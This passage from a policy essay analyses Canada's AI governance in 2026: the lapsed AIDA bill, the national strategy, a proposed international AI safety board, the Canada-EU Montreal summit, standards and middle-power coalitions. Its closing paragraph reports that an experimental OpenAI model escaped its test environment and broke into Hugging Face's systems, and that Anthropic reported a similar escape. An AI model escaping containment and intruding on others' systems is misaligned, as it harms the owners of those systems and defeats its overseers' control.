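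Canada's position also differs from Singapore's in 2009. Canada is a G7 insider and can invite other countries when it holds the presidency, as Australia did at Brisbane, but in developing frontier models it is closer to the 3G.

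## Ottawa's AI policy and rival advice on coalitions, law and standards

At the start of autumn 2026, Canada had a national AI strategy and new partnerships but no general law on AI. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for businesses. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to $25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" mostly to later regulations, and its commissioner would have worked under the minister responsible for promoting the industry. AIDA died when Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025. Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national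 AI strategy* reports that lawyers don't expect another bill like it.

Mark Carney's government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the full text of *AI for All*. Most of its targets are domestic, and the best known is to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The government thinks low trust is holding adoption back, and cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. The last of the strategy's six pillars, on alliances, commits Canada to align standards with trusted partners, invest with them and help Canadian companies sell abroad. The government counts 20 economic and defence partnerships signed in the previous year, 11 of which cover AI.

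One of these efforts is the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 along with a joint declaration of intent on AI (Khan, 2026, *Canada, Germany sign AI declaration, launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). Ottawa wants to extend it to like-minded countries in Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Gulf. Marijan calls this the strategy's most promising geopolitical idea, but objects that the strategy doesn't explain how the cooperation would work or name the forums where Canada intends to lead.

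### A safety board and a summit in Montreal

In September Carney raised the idea of an international AI safety body with other leaders. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, then discussed it with G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

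The name in that headline recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The financial board has no treaty powers. Its finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including China's, agree on standards and review one another's progress, but each country must enforce the standards through its own law. If Ottawa has a similar design in mind, the AI board will need members with working AI regulators at home.

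The largest diplomatic result of the autumn came from the Canada-EU summit in Montreal on 29 and 30 October. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists more than twenty new measures and says Canada is working towards becoming the EU's first "Associate Member", a status short of accession. Many of the measures are still plans, and Scott's *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (2026) counts only three of the technology announcements as having moved beyond the proposal stage: the digital trade talks, the competition pact and the supercomputers.

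| Subject | Position after the summit |
|---|---|
| European supercomputers | Canada has joined the programme, and its researchers and firms can apply for time on JUPITER in Germany |
| Digital trade agreement | Negotiations finished, not yet in force |
| Competition agreement | Negotiations finished |
| Next Horizon Europe research programme | Negotiations to begin |
| AI safety assessments | Both sides will work towards recognising each other's |
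| Associate membership | Both sides will try to define it by the 2027 summit |

The last date comes from the leaders' joint statement, according to Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026). In that statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) also promise to coordinate in the G7 and G20 and to bring their standards closer together through their existing trade agreement, CETA.

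### A general law or targeted ones

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, sees a contradiction in this diplomacy. When Solomon attended the AI summit in India in early 2026, Canada was presenting itself as the anchor of a middle-power alternative to the AI race between the United States and China, but it had no functioning AI law and no meaningful protections for workers. The think tank argues that countries prove their sovereignty by keeping rules that a corporation or a powerful state opposes. By that test, Canada has little to point to because it has hardly any such rules.

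Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, made more specific recommendations at a Toronto conference in May 2026, summarised by Sahar (2026) in *AI Governance*. He wants Canada to pass comprehensive AI legislation, create an independent and technically competent oversight body, and ratify the Council of Europe treaty it signed in 2025. He thinks the United States has left a vacuum in AI norms that Canada, Australia and EU countries could fill. As evidence that AI laws spread between countries, he cites Peru and Vietnam, which have adopted laws closely modelled on the EU's.

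But those countries copied the EU, and Canada's market is much smaller. CIGI's *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* makes this the main objection. A company that wants to sell to 450 million Europeans has to accept their rules, but it can skip Canada. The cost of a separate Canadian regime would fall mostly on Canadian firms. In the technology sector, 85% of these have fewer than ten employees and no compliance team. Ariel Laver, a lawyer quoted by Canadian Lawyer, heard from the industry that AIDA might have been even more restrictive than the EU's AI Act. In a Canadian Press interview carried by paNOW, Solomon said there is a "sweet spot" between European over-regulation and the American and Chinese approaches.

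The best defence of targeted laws rests more on the rule of law than on cost. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* argues that the number of AI rules matters less than whether the government's own power over AI is subject to law. Canada does fairly well by this measure. Federal departments that automate decisions about people must complete and publish an impact assessment, give notice, explain the decision and provide for human oversight. The US government, by contrast, has controlled AI companies through procurement and export orders, acting quickly and largely at its own discretion. Other Canadian laws already cover some private-sector uses of AI. Osler's *Finding the balance* gives the example of Quebec's privacy law, which lets people have a human review a fully automated decision.

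But Just Security also concedes that private companies in Canada face mostly voluntary commitments, with no clear oversight authority, and may not keep those commitments under commercial pressure. Solomon has since promised a regulator that would fill part of this gap, as Nichols (2026) reported in September in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. How far this answers the critics depends on whether Parliament gives the regulator power over AI developers or only over online harms.

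The two camps are closer than they first appear. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives says governments "do not always need new laws". It would apply human rights, labour, consumer and competition law to AI, and use public procurement to demand audits and human oversight. It differs from Solomon mainly in wanting governments to enforce these laws against large companies and to set up public alternatives to those companies.

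Canada helped to found GPAI without a general AI law, and Japan led the Hiroshima process in 2023, two years before it passed an AI statute, which has no penalties. These examples count against the strong claim that a general law has to come first. But the two efforts produced research and voluntary codes. Canada's new work with the EU is more demanding, because European officials can't recognise a Canadian safety assessment unless somebody in Canada has the authority to make one and a published standard to make it against. A narrow law could provide both the authority and the standard. Ratifying the Council of Europe treaty may not need a general law either, because the treaty lets states deal with most private companies through "other measures".

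Momani has no known writing on this question. In their 2023 column, she, Beatty and Nossal attacked governments that preferred sound bites to policy work, and a critic of Canada's AI diplomacy could make the same complaint. But the column was about diplomacy and defence, and doesn't indicate whether she would want a general AI law.

### Working with rivals

The strategy and the Montreal statement both refer repeatedly to trusted or like-minded partners. This makes practical sense, because countries that share computing capacity, research and security information need some confidence that their partners won't misuse them. Small groups with similar values also save time. In Global News' *Canada’s UN ambassador says Carney’s Davos speech is being implemented* (2026), David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, says such groups let like-minded countries "pool work". He gives the example of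 the Mountains Group, in which Canada works on human rights with Australia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. The safe adoption of AI is among the issues Canada pursues through such groups.

Marijan argues that managing the most dangerous uses of AI, such as military AI and autonomous systems, will require talks with states whose values differ sharply from Canada's, as well as with its friends. Stability in the Cold War, she says, often depended as much on dialogue among competitors as on cooperation among friends. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. They could make both agreements without trusting each other's intentions because they shared an interest in avoiding an accidental war.

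The weak point in the analogy is that Canada was not a party to either agreement. A middle power can't negotiate restraint for the states that own the weapons. It can host talks and make proposals, as when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Those meetings helped prepare for the partial test ban of 1963, but the ban still required nuclear-armed governments that wanted it.

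Official policy is also less exclusive than the strategy's language. Carney describes his "variable geometry" as coalitions built on shared interests and only "occasionally shared values". His climate example includes technology standards drafted by China and India. Lametti has called re-establishing good relations with both countries a vital Canadian interest, and says Canada is adding to its traditional alliances, not abandoning them. So Marijan is asking Ottawa to apply to AI a principle it already accepts elsewhere.

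The proposed safety board will be an early test. A board limited to the G7 could probably start sooner, which matters if Solomon is right about the urgency. But it would leave out the Chinese companies whose models anyone in Canada or elsewhere can download and run. The Financial Stability Board includes China because a banking crisis there would spread. The same reasoning applies to a model that helps people attack computer networks, although governments may be less willing to share information about such a model than about a weak bank.

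The Quincy Institute's *Will Carney's Davos Speech Help Build a Better International Order?* warns that flexible coalitions could draw governments' energy away from reforming institutions that include everyone, and so speed up the fragmentation of international law. AI has few such institutions, but states outside the coalitions would still have to live with the results, which was the complaint of the small states in the 3G.

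Momani's publications offer some support to both sides. Her wariness of China and Russia fits a preference for like-minded partners, while her co-written column on the quarrel with India is a reminder that such partners don't always support one another. She doesn't say in these publications whether Ottawa should discuss AI with Beijing.

### Sovereign systems that work together

How far sovereignty conflicts with interoperability depends on what a government means by sovereignty, and speakers at the Toronto conference used the word in at least two ways. Executives from Bell and TELUS wanted Canadian ownership of the whole chain, from data centres and storage to the network and the encryption. They mainly feared that a foreign entity could switch off systems that run critical national operations. Mark Daley, Western University's chief AI officer, defined sovereignty as having real choices,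 so that no single foreign actor can change the terms of access to something critical.

American law supports the executives' position. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel a US-incorporated cloud company to hand over data even if the server is in Canada. A hospital that wants to rule this out has to keep its records with a provider outside American jurisdiction, or on its own machines, as Unity Health in Toronto does. Data is also exposed in transit, since about 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, according to a CIGI estimate cited by McLauchlan (2026) in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Canada and the EU are taking first steps towards a direct cable.

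None of this has to make systems incompatible. Ownership determines who can shut a system down or demand its data, while interoperability depends on whether its formats, interfaces and tests match those of other systems. Canada could in principle run its own models on its own machines and still exchange data with allies, much as NATO members buy different rifles that fire the same cartridge. The fragmentation that Marijan warns of is a risk mainly where countries don't coordinate on formats, interfaces and tests, and the "digital borders" in the 2024 scenarios that Momani co-wrote are an extreme version of that fragmentation. Momani has no known text on technical standards themselves.

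Common standards also save a lot of duplicated work. If ten countries each require their own safety assessment, a company that wants to sell in all of them needs ten. The governments could agree in pairs to accept each other's assessments, but they would have to negotiate 45 separate agreements. If all ten adopt one standard and trust one another's assessors, the company needs only one assessment. Canada and the EU already have a model for this in CETA, which has a protocol on accepting each other's test results for products such as toys and electrical equipment.

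Canada and the EU have slowly moved toward mutual recognition in their AI work. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025), the promise to align standards concerned digital credentials, which people use to prove who they are online. The Montreal commitments extended the aim of mutual recognition to AI safety assessments. Mutual recognition is easier for toys, because a toy doesn't change after it is tested. A developer can update a model every few weeks, and the same model may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, so regulators would have to agree on when an assessment is no longer valid.

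Daley calls standards Canada's most underused diplomatic tool and wants Ottawa to place many more technically credible researchers on the international committees that write them. This would probably cost less than anything else the government has been advised to do on AI. It also suits a country with more research talent than market power, because a committee member who understands the problem can shape a draft regardless of her country's size.

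Standards can specify how to measure whether a hiring system discriminates, but legislatures still have to decide how much discrimination is unlawful and who pays for it. Standards can also arrive too late for the laws that depend on them. Just Security cites this delay as one reason the EU began to soften and postpone parts of its AI Act. A common standard also would not have helped in June 2026, when the American order cut Canadians off from two models, because Canada would have needed another model of similar quality.

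### How much leverage middle powers have

Brookings argues that middle powers can keep meaningful control over their technology if they act together. Daley makes a version of this argument for Canada. He points out that Canada has nothing that every AI developer needs, unlike the Netherlands, which is home to the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. He argues that Canada's main lever is to join a coalition so large that the leading AI powers can't ignore its conditions for market access. Members could also trade their strengths. He imagines Canada hosting a Dutch-designed supercomputer in northern Quebec, run on hydroelectric power, in exchange for access to Dutch semiconductor technology.

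The populations are large enough. Canada and the EU together have about 490 million people. Adding Brazil, Japan and South Korea, which Scott says they want closer ties with, brings the total to around 880 million, over two and a half times the US population. Canada would account for less than 5% of that total, so the EU would have most of the bargaining power.

Such a coalition could succeed if an AI company would lose more by leaving its members' markets than by following its rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule would cost the company 3% of its revenue. If Canada provided 2% of the company's revenue and threatened alone to close its market, the company would do better to leave, but it would do better to comply if the threat came from a coalition that provided 30%. The company also has to believe the threat, but shutting out a leading model would hurt hospitals, banks and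 software firms across the coalition, and each member would be tempted to make a separate deal. A decent alternative to the American models makes the threat more believable by reducing that damage.

This is a better reason for public spending on AI than national pride. Canada is building a public supercomputer under an $890-million programme, and Solomon told McLauchlan that it could become part of the European network. Ottawa is also taking a financial stake in Cohere, the Toronto developer that is effectively acquiring its German peer Aleph Alpha. These assets are modest compared with those of the American industry. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, private investors have put $471 billion into American AI since 2013, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon control most of the cloud infrastructure that large-scale development depends on.

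Figures like these support the opposing view, that private firms will write the rules and governments will mostly react. The same think tank also cites a study that found ten American technology lobby groups had made 260 complaints to US trade negotiators about regulation in more than 40 countries, with Canada among the main targets. Vass Bednar, a Canadian technology policy expert, told The Logic that "a coalition of the willing is great" but asked what else Canada is going to do. She said Canada has been reluctant to confront the technology giants for fear of American retaliation.

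But governments can control the companies, as the June order to Anthropic showed. For years, the EU has made American companies change their products. A government therefore seems to need a large market or legal authority over the developer to have leverage, and Canada by itself has neither.

A coalition could give Canada a share of the first, but so far Canada has little to show for the effort. A policy adviser at an event covered by BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* argued that Carney's Davos speech had seen little meaningful follow-up. Montreal has since produced some, namely access to a supercomputer and an unratified trade agreement, but neither puts pressure on anyone yet. The 3G, the coalition Momani studied with Cooper, asked for much less and won invitations and consultation but no vote.

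Market access also gives no leverage over models that a company hasn't put on sale. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported a similar escape less than two weeks later. Just Security concludes that middle powers can't regulate the laboratories that build such systems, and it is probably right about unreleased models. Canada would need the cooperation of the American government, which has jurisdiction over OpenAI and Anthropic.
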